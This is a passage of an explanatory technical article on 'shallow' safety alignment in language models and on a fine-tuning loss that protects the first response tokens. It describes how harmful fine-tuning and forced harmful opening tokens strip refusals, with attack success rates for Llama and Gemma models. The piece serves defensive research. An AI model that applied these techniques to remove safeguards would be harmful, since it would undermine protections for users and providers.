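# Fine-tuning losses that protect a safety-trained model's first response tokens

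## Why do the first few tokens matter when a safety-trained model is fine-tuned?

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of items. At each step, the model uses the user's request and everything it has written so far to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software then picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The probability of a whole response is therefore the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Because every token becomes input for all the later ones, a response that opens with "Sure, here is" soon diverges from one that opens with "I cannot".

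Developers first train a base model on a very large body of text. The base model continues text fluently but rarely declines a request. Safety training then turns it into an aligned model, which refuses harmful requests. This training usually combines supervised training on human-written responses with methods that learn from preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model scores the language model's responses, and training favours the high-scoring ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model.

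Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, here a set of example prompts with the responses the model should give. A company might do this to get summaries in its house style, or database queries that fit its own tables. Standard fine-tuning uses the cross-entropy loss, which adds up −log p for every token in the example responses, where p is the probability the model currently gives that token. A token at p = 0.9 adds about 0.1, and a token at p = 0.001 adds about 6.9. The training software computes the gradient, which is how much the total would change with each of the model's weights, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the total. Over many steps, the tokens in the examples become more probable. The loss has no term for what those tokens mean, so an example that answers a request for malware changes the weights by the same procedure as an example that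 summarises a meeting. Harmful fine-tuning is fine-tuning on data that includes harmful requests with compliant answers, whether someone put them there on purpose or by accident.

Often, one party supplies the data and another runs the training. In the usual arrangement, described in OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, a customer uploads a file of at least ten example prompts with the outputs it wants, and OpenAI trains the model. The provider chooses the loss used to train on the customer's examples. OpenAI then assesses the result in 13 safety categories and blocks deployment if too many test cases fail in any of them. OpenAI is closing this service, according to its *Deprecations* page. It stopped accepting new organisations on 7 May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Google and Amazon still offer managed fine-tuning, according to the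 software company Tessl, and anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public.

### How deep safety training goes

The idea that the start of a response deserves special treatment comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025), first circulated in June 2024, they argued that safety training changes a model mainly in the first few tokens of its responses, and they called this shallow safety alignment.

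Safety-trained models tend to begin their refusals with the same few words. Qi and colleagues tested two aligned models on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories of misuse. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Google's Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began 96.7% of its responses with "I am unable". To test whether these phrases themselves make responses safer, the researchers took the corresponding base models, forced each response to begin with a refusal phrase, and let the model write the rest. GPT-4 judged whether the result was harmful.

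| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B base: harmful responses | Gemma-7B base: harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Starting a response with a few refusal tokens thus has most of the effect of safety training, even in models that have had none. In ordinary text, people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to do what they refused, and a base model learns this pattern from its training text. A longer phrase also helps, because "I cannot" can continue in more ways than "I cannot fulfill".

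This establishes that a shortcut exists: safety training could succeed by making refusal phrases likely at the start and changing little else. Whether it really takes the shortcut is a separate matter, and to examine it Qi and colleagues compared aligned and base models position by position. Their yardstick was KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For two next-token distributions P and Q,

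D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_v P(v) · log [P(v) / Q(v)],

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The value is zero when the two distributions are equal. Suppose an aligned model gives "I" a probability of 0.95 as the first token and the base model gives it 0.10. With all other tokens lumped together, the divergence is about 2.0. If the two probabilities were 0.50 and 0.45, it would be about 0.005.

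The researchers paired each HEx-PHI instruction with a harmful answer from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo. They then fed these answers to the aligned and base models and recorded the divergence between them at every token position. Because both models received the same harmful text, the divergence measures how differently the aligned model would continue if it had already complied up to that point. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than afterwards. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern in the newer Llama-3.1-8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 at later ones. Safety training therefore does alter the later positions, but much less than the early ones.

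But KL divergence doesn't show whether a difference makes the model safer, so behaviour is better evidence here. When Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the first five tokens of a harmful answer and let it continue, its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that it answers harmfully, rose from near zero to 42.1%. With forty tokens, the ASR reached 57.0%, so nearly three quarters of the rise came with the first five.

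Other kinds of later training also change the start of a response. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports that in models that learned mathematics through reinforcement learning, token distributions shifted most, on average, near the beginning of a response, with a smaller rise towards the end and large shifts scattered through individual responses. On school mathematics problems, *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B put nearly all its probability on a single first token, while its base model spread the probability more widely. Yet forcing the tuned model to start with a different token hardly changed how often it answered correctly. Safety training is therefore not alone in strongly affecting the first tokens, but refusals are distinctive in how much the outcome depends on them.

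### Why the change gathers at the start

Qi and colleagues attribute this concentration in the first few tokens to the training data. Supervised training contains no refusals that begin partway through a harmful response, because people don't write example responses that way. In RLHF, the model is rewarded for responses it has produced itself. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalised for what it would write after one. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) adds that RLHF and DPO both penalise distance from the starting model, which favours changing a few influential early tokens because this makes responses safe with little departure from that model.

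Preference data in general provides some support for this. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025; the first author is a different Qi) cut the responses in preference datasets short and trained on what remained. In one large dataset, a reward model trained on only the first 40% of each response outperformed one trained on full responses. But 40% of a response is usually far more than five tokens, so this result shows that the preference signal is stronger towards the start of a response, but is little evidence about the very sharp concentration in refusals.

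In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation based on the gradient. Under cross-entropy, the gradient on the correct token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token, so a token the model already expects contributes almost no gradient. Once "I cannot" is in place, the base model already predicts much of the rest of the refusal. The later tokens therefore supply little gradient, and the weights change mostly to make the opening more likely.

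If the base model gives each next token of the response a probability above 1 − ε from some position onwards, it can be proved that the gradient of the next-token probabilities at those positions is smaller than C·√(2ε), where C is an upper bound on how strongly the weights affect the model's raw scores. Supervised training and DPO therefore get most of their gradient from the earlier positions. One training step changes the model's predictions at the later positions only slightly, so the assumption still holds in a slightly weaker form and the same argument applies to the next step.

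Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong. When they measured Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the harmful instructions and paired responses that Qi and colleagues had released, the probability of the next token did rise sharply after the first positions, but it leveled off nearer 0.5 than 1. With ε at 0.5, the bound is C, which rules out nothing. The theorem also requires a smaller step size as the number of steps grows, so it covers only a limited amount of total training. I read the theorem as an explanation of the effect's direction, and the measured curves as the evidence. Those curves rise for harmful responses as well as for refusals, which matters below.

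Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reached a similar conclusion by analysing reinforcement learning. Suppose some function gives each complete response a harm score between 0 and 1, and training lowers the expected score while a KL penalty keeps the model near its base version. Let h_t be the expected harm once the first t tokens are fixed. Young proved that position t contributes to the gradient exactly the covariance between h_t and the score function, which is the gradient of the log-probability of the token at t. If every token the model might choose at that position leaves the expected harm the same, the covariance is zero and the position contributes nothing to the gradient. Young calls the point after which harm is settled the harm horizon. The gradient of expected harm is zero beyond it, and neither more data nor better optimisation will change this, because a shallow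 solution is the optimum for that objective.

How much this explains depends on how early in a response its harmfulness is settled. The forced openings in the table above suggest that this happens early but not instantly, since the Llama base model still produced a harmful response 16.4% of the time after "I cannot". Young's result has a graded version for such cases, in which the gradient at a position shrinks along with the amount of harm still undecided there. Young also points out that all positions share the same weights, so training on the opening can change the model's predictions at later positions without making them safer. This could explain the residual divergence of about 0.5 on Llama-3.1-8B, although nobody has shown that it does.

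Bach and colleagues propose a different mechanism. They argue that early tokens receive a stronger training signal because they have shorter chains of dependency behind them and influence every later prediction, while the signal for later tokens decays. They define a measure of gradient size at each position, but the charts in their main text plot KL divergence and counts of tokens that the base model favours more than the aligned model does. They therefore argue for the decay but don't plot it in the main text.

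An experiment by Qi and colleagues helps to choose between these accounts. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful instructions with refusals, and in half the cases the refusal came only after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The divergence from the base model at later positions rose markedly, and the ASR after five forced harmful tokens fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. This should have been hard to do if the signal simply faded with distance from the start. It seems more likely that later positions learn little from ordinary safety data because fitting that data requires little change there. *ShallowDefend* (2026) also suggests this. Its training has the model assess a request before deciding, and the divergence spreads across the assessment and peaks around the decision token.

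### What harmful fine-tuning does, position by position

When a model's safety depends on its first few response tokens, fine-tuning can also remove it easily by changing those tokens. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 pairs of harmful instructions and harmful answers, using the standard loss, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 64 examples per step. They tracked the average cross-entropy loss and gradient size at each token position in the training answers. They also had the fine-tuned model respond to the HEx-PHI instructions and measured its KL divergence from the original aligned model at each token position in those responses.

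All three quantities were largest over the first few tokens. The aligned model gives a compliant opening very little probability, so the loss there starts high, and a high loss brings a large gradient. Further into the answer the picture changes. With a compliant opening already in the text, the aligned model differs much less from its base version, which continues harmful answers readily, and there is less left to learn. The early positions therefore drifted furthest from the aligned model, and they did so within a few steps:

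| Gradient steps | ASR |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 76.4% |
| 6 | 87.9% |

Six steps at this batch size amount to three or four passes over a hundred examples. That is too little training to teach a model of this size much about weapons or fraud, and the base model already answered 68.6% of the same requests harmfully. Fine-tuning more likely removed the refusals and exposed abilities that safety training had left intact. Harmless training data can also disturb the opening tokens, though how much depends on the task.

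The study covers only one model and one small dataset. It shows that the opening tokens change most while the refusals disappear, but not that the first causes the second. Qi and colleagues therefore conjecture that, if the opening tokens determine whether a response is safe, keeping their distributions close to those of the aligned model during fine-tuning should preserve the refusals, even when the training data would otherwise weaken them.

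Limiting how much fine-tuning can change the opening tokens is attractive for two reasons. First, a response that still opens with a refusal will mostly continue as one, as the base models did after a forced refusal phrase, so the later tokens need less protection. Second, most of the customer's task lies in those later tokens, which remain free to adapt. A summary or a worked solution, for example, runs well past its fifth token. Deepening the original safety training so that the model refused even after a harmful beginning made it only slightly more robust to fine-tuning, and harmful datasets could still break its safety.

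Qi and colleagues therefore changed the fine-tuning loss. Their constrained loss weakens learning at each token position as the model's predictions there move away from the aligned model's, and it does so much sooner for the first five tokens than for the rest. They meant it as both a defence and a test. If constraining only the opening tokens preserves the model's refusals, then fine-tuning must have been removing those refusals mainly by changing the opening tokens.

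## How does the constrained loss work?

For each token in the customer's example responses, the constrained loss compares the probability from the model in training with the probability from a frozen copy of the aligned model. Let p_t and a_t be these two probabilities for the token at position t, given the same prompt and the example's preceding tokens. The ratio r_t = p_t / a_t starts at 1, because training begins from the aligned model, and rises as the model learns the token.

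For one example response, the loss of Qi and colleagues is

L = − Σ_t (2/β_t) · log σ(β_t · log r_t),

where the sum runs over all positions in the response and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training lowers the average of L over the examples.

The innermost term, the log-ratio log r_t, is zero when the two models give the training token the same probability. It is about 2.3 after a tenfold rise in the token's probability and about −2.3 after a tenfold fall. The log-ratio is multiplied by the constraint strength β_t, which is set for each position and stays fixed throughout training (Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest). The sigmoid flattens out for large inputs, so once β_t · log r_t is well above zero, a further rise in the token's probability hardly changes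 the sigmoid's output. The negative logarithm turns this output into a loss, which is near zero when the sigmoid is near 1. The factor 2/β_t sets the size of the gradient at the start of training, for a reason explained below.

Suppose the aligned model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.001 as the first word of its answer to a harmful request, the customer's example starts with "Sure", and β_t is 2. The loss at this position starts at log 2, or about 0.69, and falls to 0.01 when the probability reaches 0.01. Raising the probability further would barely reduce the loss, although the model would still choose "Sure" only once in a hundred responses. Standard cross-entropy for the same token starts at 6.9 and is still 4.6 when the probability reaches 0.01, so training still pushes strongly to make the token more probable.

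Qi and colleagues based the form of the loss partly on DPO, which also passes a log-ratio through a sigmoid. DPO computes the ratio for each whole response, then subtracts the worse response's ratio from the better one's. The constrained loss computes the ratio for each token and doesn't need a worse response, so it works on an ordinary fine-tuning dataset.

### The gradient weight

The gradient shows more directly what the loss does during training. Since σ(β log r) equals r^β / (1 + r^β), the loss at one position is

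(2/β_t) · log(1 + r_t^(−β_t)).

The aligned probability a_t is a constant, so any change in log r_t is a change in log p_t. Differentiating with respect to log p_t gives −2/(1 + r_t^β_t), and the chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to the model's weights:

−w_t · ∇log p_t, where w_t = 2/(1 + r_t^β_t).

The gradient of cross-entropy at the same position is −∇log p_t, so the gradient of the constrained loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by a single number, the gradient weight w_t. Qi and colleagues write this weight as w_t = 2σ(β_t · Δ_t), where Δ_t is the aligned log-probability minus the fine-tuned one. Since Δ_t = −log r_t, this is equal to 2/(1 + r_t^β_t).

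| Change in the training token's probability | w_t at β = 0.1 | w_t at β = 0.5 | w_t at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold fall | 1.11 | 1.52 | 1.98 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twofold rise | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Tenfold rise | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Hundredfold rise | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.0002 |

For example, at β = 0.5, a tenfold rise in a token's probability gives a weight of 2/(1 + 10^0.5) ≈ 2/(1 + 3.16) ≈ 0.48, and a hundredfold rise gives 2/(1 + 10) ≈ 0.18. The weight drops to one half when the probability has risen by a factor of 3^(1/β), which is about 1.7 at β = 2, 9 at β = 0.5 and about 59,000 at β = 0.1.

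Because no probability can exceed 1, the ratio can never exceed 1/a_t. A token to which the aligned model gives a probability of 0.5 can at most double, and its weight stays at 0.40 or above even when β is 2. A token that starts at 0.0001 can rise ten-thousandfold, and at β = 2 its weight is already down to 0.02 when it reaches 0.001. The loss therefore slows learning most for tokens to which the aligned model gives very low probability, and the first word of a compliant answer to a harmful request is usually such a token. At β = 0.1 the slowing is mild for every token, which is why the later positions can learn the customer's task. Even a token that climbs from 0.0001 to 1 still has a weight of 0.57.

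The weight depends on the relative change in a token's probability, which doesn't always match the effect on behaviour. At β = 2, a rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand nearly stops learning, though users would never notice it. But if the aligned model opens its response to a borderline request with "Sure" 30% of the time, that probability can rise to 1 with a ratio of only 3.3, leaving the weight at 0.17. The loss therefore protects uncertain refusals less than firm ones. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a related weakness in DPO, whose log-ratio is poorly calibrated where the reference probability is small and undefined where it is zero. In theory, language models don't assign a probability of exactly zero, but reference probabilities are likely to be smallest for the opening tokens of harmful answers.

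### Why training starts at full strength

At the first step, every ratio is 1, so every weight is 2/(1 + 1) = 1 regardless of β_t. The factor 2/β_t in the loss ensures this, as Qi and colleagues explain in a footnote. Without it, the weight would start at β_t/2, which is 1 for a strength of 2 but only 0.05 for a strength of 0.1. The model would then at first learn the later tokens twenty times more slowly than the tokens the loss is meant to protect.

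A drawback of the constraint is that it has no effect at first. The first gradient equals that of standard fine-tuning, which removes most refusals within a few steps on harmful examples. If the first few steps are large, they can move the model past the point where the weights would have slowed the change. Qi and colleagues therefore add a warm-up, raising the learning rate linearly over the first ten steps to keep updates small while the loss hardly restrains them.

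Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Minor SFT loss for LLM fine-tune*, derived almost the same weight from DPO. They removed the worse response and kept the sigmoid factor from DPO's gradient, multiplying it by 2 because it equals 0.5 when training starts. But they use a single weight for the whole response. That weight depends on the sum of the tokens' log-ratios, so a large rise in the log-ratio at any position slows learning equally at every position. This loss can limit how far the model drifts overall, but it can't constrain the first tokens more than the rest.

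To measure how the fading weight affects ordinary training, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Instruct on a private dataset and tested it on three question sets, including FinanceIQ. Their loss gave the highest accuracy on all three, but it needed a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, twice the best rate for standard fine-tuning, which they attribute to the fading weight. Even at the higher rate, the average log-ratio per token stayed below that of standard fine-tuning throughout training. The study did not test safety and used a low constraint strength of 0.04, but it shows that a higher learning rate can make up for some of the lost gradient. The same β_t therefore does not guarantee the same degree of protection when other training settings change.

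### Between cross-entropy and a hinge

The two extremes of β_t help to explain the behaviour in between. In terms of Δ_t, the loss at one position is (2/β_t) · log(1 + e^(β_t·Δ_t)). For small β_t, Qi and colleagues expand this expression around zero and obtain

(2/β_t) · log 2 + Δ_t,

with an error of at most ½ · β_t · Δ_t². The first term is a constant. Δ_t is log a_t − log p_t, and log a_t is a constant too, which leaves −log p_t, the ordinary cross-entropy. Since the error grows with the square of Δ_t, the approximation is best early in training and weakens as a token moves away from its starting probability. This is visible in the table, where the weight at β = 0.1 is 0.97 after a twofold rise and 0.77 after a hundredfold one.

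For large β_t, the same expression approaches 2 · max(Δ_t, 0), which is called a hinge because it is flat on one side of a point and slopes on the other. If the training token is at least as probable as it was in the aligned model, the loss and gradient are both zero. If the token has become less probable, the loss is twice the gap between the log-probabilities and the gradient weight is 2, so training raises the token's probability at up to twice the usual rate. A token can become less probable because all examples train the same weights, so learning one response can make the words of another less likely. The loss does not lower a token's probability after it has risen.

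### A derivation from reinforcement learning

Qi and colleagues also derived the loss from a reinforcement learning problem in which a KL penalty holds the model near its reference at each position. They took the set-up from Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, who wanted to steer a frozen model towards responses with a high reward. In this set-up, choosing the next token is an action, and the reward arrives only when the response is complete. The value of an unfinished response is the reward it would earn on average if the frozen model wrote the rest. At each position, the aim is to choose the next-token distribution π that maximises

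(expected gain in value from the next token) − β_t · D_KL(π ‖ π_aligned).

Mudgal and colleagues put the adjustable number in front of the gain, whereas Qi and colleagues put it in front of the KL term and let it vary by position. At any one position the two are equivalent. Mudgal and colleagues proved that the problem has a single best solution, which in the notation of Qi and colleagues is

π*(z) = π_aligned(z) · e^(V(z)/β_t) / Z.

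Here z is a candidate token, V(z) is the value of the response after adding it, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Tokens that lead to higher rewards gain probability, and the effect is stronger when β_t is smaller. If one token's value exceeds another's by 1, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by 1.6 when β_t is 2 and by about 22,000 when β_t is 0.1.

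A fine-tuning dataset contains responses but no rewards, so the value has to come from somewhere else. As in the derivation of DPO, the formula can be solved for it:

V(z) = β_t · log(π*(z)/π_aligned(z)) + β_t · log Z.

Qi and colleagues then assume that the customer's training token y_t is better than what the aligned model would have written. They set the probability of this to σ(V(y_t) − average V), where the average is over tokens drawn from the aligned model. When the expression for V goes into this formula, log Z cancels, and the result is

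σ( β_t · log(π*(y_t)/π_aligned(y_t)) + β_t · D_KL(π_aligned ‖ π*) ).

The KL term comes from the average. Qi and colleagues reverse its two distributions and define V as the value under the best solution, whereas the theorem of Mudgal and colleagues uses the value under the frozen model. Neither slip affects the final loss, because the next step requires only that the KL divergence be nonnegative, and V no longer appears.

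In that next step, the model in training takes the place of π* in the log-ratio, and the objective becomes the sum over positions of (1/β_t) times the logarithm of this probability. Qi and colleagues drop the KL term because it still contains π*, which is unknown. The term can't be negative, and the sigmoid and the logarithm are both increasing functions, so dropping it can't make the objective larger. The result is a lower bound on the objective. This bound equals the constrained loss multiplied by −½, so minimising the loss maximises the bound.

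If the missing term had been kept, the gradient weight would have been 2/(1 + e^(β_t·K) · r_t^β_t), where K is the unknown divergence. This is smaller than w_t whenever K is above zero, so the loss as used lets the model learn for longer than the objective it was derived from. The derivation also treats every training token as an improvement, including the first word of a harmful answer. The only protection for safety is the choice of a larger β_t for the opening tokens.

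### What the loss really constrains

The reinforcement learning problem's best solution stays a definite distance from the aligned model, but for a typical fine-tuning dataset, the constrained loss's best solution does not. The loss at a position, (2/β_t) · log(1 + r_t^(−β_t)), falls as the training token's probability rises, whatever the value of β_t. If each prompt has one fixed answer, the loss is therefore lowest when p_t = 1 for every token in that answer, as is cross-entropy. The two losses differ in how quickly training approaches this minimum at each position.

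Qi and colleagues prove a stronger result for the hinge, the limit of large β_t. The hinge is zero only if the fine-tuned model's next-token distribution equals the aligned model's. If the hinge is zero, every token that can occur in the data must be at least as probable under the fine-tuned model as under the aligned one. If every token in the vocabulary can occur, then no token has lost probability, and because both sets of probabilities sum to 1, none has gained any either.

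The theorem explicitly requires that every token in the vocabulary have some chance of coming next at every context in the data. Ordinary datasets don't meet this condition. With a single answer that starts with "Sure", the hinge only requires that "Sure" be at least as probable as before. A model that starts every answer with "Sure" meets that requirement as well as the aligned model does, so the match guaranteed by the theorem does not follow.

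Conflicting answers to the same prompt restore some of the pull towards the aligned model. Suppose half the examples for a prompt start with "I" and half with "Sure", while the aligned model gives "I" a probability of 0.95 and "Sure" 0.05. Cross-entropy is lowest when both are at 0.5. The constrained loss with β = 2 is lowest when "Sure" is at about 0.15, because raising it further would lower the probability of "I", which the loss penalizes at this position. With β = 0.1, the best value for "Sure" is about 0.46. Similar prompts with different answers may have a somewhat similar effect, since the model can't learn each of them in isolation. But a dataset in which every harmful request gets a compliant answer has no such conflict.

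A true KL penalty works without any conflict in the data. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) writes out the cross-entropy gradient for each vocabulary item's score: p − 1 for the training token and p for every other token, where p is the item's current probability. Each update therefore raises the training token's score and lowers all the others. The constrained loss multiplies these numbers by w_t, which is always positive, so it changes their size but never their direction. Now add to cross-entropy a penalty of λ · D_KL(π_aligned ‖ π_θ), where π_θ is the model in training and λ sets the penalty's strength. This adds λ · (p − a) to each item's gradient, where a is the item's probability under the aligned model, and so pulls every token back towards its old value. The two forces balance when the training token's probability is

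(1 + λ · a_t)/(1 + λ).

For a token whose probability starts at 0.001, with λ = 9, the balance is at about 0.10, and longer training alone will not raise the probability further. The constrained loss has no such balance point below 1.

How much protection can a fading gradient offer, then? Suppose, as a simplification, that each step raises log p_t by an amount proportional to w_t. Reaching a ratio of r then takes

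½ · [1 + (r^β − 1)/(β · log r)]

times as many steps as it would with cross-entropy.

| Rise in probability | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 1.1 times as many steps | 1.4 times | 11 times |
| Hundredfold | 1.1 times | 2.5 times | 540 times |
| Five-hundredfold | 1.2 times | 3.9 times | 10,000 times |

At β = 2, the delay is so long that the difference between slowing and stopping hardly matters in a normal run. At β = 0.5, a token's probability can rise from 0.001 to 0.5 in about four times the usual number of steps, so the difference matters a good deal. These figures leave out the effect of other positions and examples, which train the same weights and can raise a token's probability even when its own gradient has shrunk.

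They also leave out the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. Qi and colleagues used AdamW, which divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. If all gradients shrank slowly together, AdamW would eventually cancel much of the shrinkage. But their average covers roughly the last thousand steps, and 25 passes over a hundred harmful examples take only about fifty. The large early gradients are therefore still in the average when the run ends, which keeps the later steps small. In a much longer run, the protection would depend less on the absolute shrinkage of the gradients and more on how the gradient at the opening tokens compares with the gradient elsewhere.

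Researchers have found the same problem in DPO, where the reference model also appears only inside the sigmoid. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports an analysis by Azar and colleagues showing that DPO can tie the model too weakly to its reference, so that the model ends up always giving the same output. *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* (2024) attributes the problem to data where one response is almost certain to be preferred. Training then overfits to those preferences, and a regularisation term inside the sigmoid loses its influence. Data with one fixed answer per prompt is an extreme case, because the training token is always preferred.

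Some experimental evidence also suggests that a separate penalty is better at keeping a model close to its reference. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) trained models on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, then tested them on unrelated common-sense and mathematics tasks. Models trained with DPO lost significant performance on these tasks, while models trained with an explicit penalty for moving away from the reference kept theirs. The comparison concerns general abilities rather than refusals, and the methods differ in more than the penalty, so it supports the argument only by analogy.

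Another way to give training a definite end is to change its target. *SoFT* (2026) sets a minimum probability for the training token, and the target is the distribution closest to the starting model's that meets this minimum. If the starting model already gives the token enough probability, the target is the starting model's own distribution. Otherwise, the token gets exactly the minimum, and the probabilities of all other tokens shrink in proportion. For example, suppose the training token is "Sure", the minimum is 0.5, and the starting model gives "I" 0.95 and "Sure" 0.001. The target then gives "Sure" 0.5 and "I" about 0.48. This target would be a poor defence against harmful data, but it fixes where learning ends and keeps the other tokens' relative probabilities the same as in the starting model.

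The constrained loss measures change only through the training token's probability, whereas a KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose the customer's example starts with "Sure", and other training has moved most of the probability from "I" to "Here". If the probability of "Sure" is still 0.001, the ratio and the weight are both 1, just as if nothing had changed. The ratio is therefore a poorer guide to changes that come from elsewhere, but it is a good guide when the main threat is a rise in the training token's own probability. Raising "Sure" from 0.001 to 0.01 changes the ratio tenfold, even though the probability of "I" need fall by only 0.009.

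The loss contains terms only for the prompts and responses in the customer's file. In a harmful example that starts "Sure, here is", the term for the second token limits what the model learns to write after "Sure". No term covers the word "cannot" after "I", because that text isn't in the example. This may be enough for a file of harmful requests, because the loss keeps compliant openings improbable on those requests, and other harmful requests are similar. A file of meeting summaries contains no refusals, so the loss limits only how far the openings of summaries change. The model will keep refusing requests for malware only if limiting those changes also limits changes in how it responds to such requests.

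A provider can protect the model's behaviour directly by adding its own data. *Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, compared seven ways to stop fine-tuning from causing unwanted behaviour outside the training task, using a limited set of examples of good behaviour. Mixing those examples into the training data was not enough. A plain KL penalty computed on them did better than more sophisticated methods, though every gain in alignment came with some loss of capability. Such a penalty acts on the prompts where the provider wants the model to stay the same, and several later defences against harmful fine-tuning also use KL terms. The strength of these penalties needs tuning. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) found that a KL penalty applied to the whole model failed to preserve refusals when it was too weak.

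### Storage and running time

The constrained loss is less strict, but it partly makes up for this by requiring less computation. It needs only a_t from the aligned model, which is one probability for each training token, and these probabilities never change. Qi and colleagues compute them before training, in a single forward pass over the dataset, and store them with the examples. A forward pass computes predictions without gradients, so it takes much less computation than a training pass. After that, the frozen copy of the aligned model can be removed from memory. Storing the logarithm of each probability makes sense because the loss uses that form and very small probabilities can round to zero. The stored values remain correct only if the prompt format, system prompt and tokenization stay the same during training.

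Storing one 32-bit number for each of a million response tokens takes 4 megabytes. A full KL divergence requires the aligned model's probability for every item in the vocabulary. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 items, so storing those probabilities for the same dataset would take about 128 gigabytes. An implementation would therefore more likely keep the frozen model loaded and run it again at each step.

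In tests by Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat with the constrained loss took 5 to 7% longer than standard fine-tuning. The time rose from 865 to 910 seconds on a dataset of conversation summaries, from 416 to 443 on database queries, and from 402 to 429 on school mathematics. DPO requires more computation because it processes two responses for every prompt.

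## How is the constraint strength chosen for each position?

Qi and colleagues set the constraint strengths by hand, using only three values. The last column below shows how far a training token's probability must rise before its gradient weight falls to one half.

| Position in the response | β_t | Rise that halves the gradient weight |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.5 | 9-fold |
| Tokens 2 to 5 | 2 | 1.7-fold |
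| Token 6 onwards | 0.1 | 59,000-fold |

Qi and colleagues used this schedule for both models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, and for every dataset, harmful or harmless. A provider would also have to use one schedule for every dataset, because it doesn't know in advance what kind of file a customer will upload. Qi and colleagues explain why the schedule is strict at the start and loose afterwards, but not how they chose the three numbers or why the strong constraint ends after the fifth token.

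### The looser constraint on the first token

The constraint strength is 0.5 at the first token and 2 at each of the next four, although one might expect a defence of the opening tokens to be strictest at the first. Neither the preprint nor the conference version gives a reason, but the choice seems deliberate. The example commands in the code that Qi and colleagues released set a base strength of 0.1, an opening length of five tokens, a factor of 20 for the opening tokens, and a separate factor of 5 for the first. Multiplying the base strength by these factors gives the published values of 2 and 0.5. The instructions for the code don't explain the separate factor either.

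*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025), which compares the constrained loss with a newer method, lists the schedule as 0.2, 2 and 0.1, but the original paper and the code both indicate 0.5 for the first token. The 0.2 may be only a misprint, since the researchers report taking each method's training settings from its released code. If they did train with 0.2, they tested a noticeably weaker defence, because the first token's weight would halve only after a 243-fold rise in probability instead of a ninefold one.

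The constraint is probably looser on the first token because ordinary tasks need to change that token, though this is an inference. Qi and colleagues observed that safety-trained models very confidently open their answers to harmless requests with stock phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the examples in task datasets often start directly with the answer. Suppose a customer wants database queries, and the examples start with "SELECT", to which the aligned model gives a probability of 0.001. By the same simplified estimate as before, raising this to 0.5 takes about four times as many steps as with cross-entropy if β is 0.5, and about 10,000 times as many if β is 2. After "SELECT", the aligned model already expects a query, so the probabilities of the next four tokens need to rise much less, and a strong constraint on them does less harm.

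A weaker constraint on the first token may also be acceptable because of how refusals are worded. Both models usually begin a refusal with "I", which can also begin a helpful answer, and the words that follow, such as "cannot", "apologize" or "am unable", express the refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat still avoided a harmful response in 57.9% of cases after five forced tokens of a harmful answer, so its predictions after the first token are worth protecting too. A run with β at 2 for all five opening tokens would show the benefits and drawbacks of the exception for the first token, but Qi and colleagues report no such run.

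### Uniform strengths compared with the published schedule

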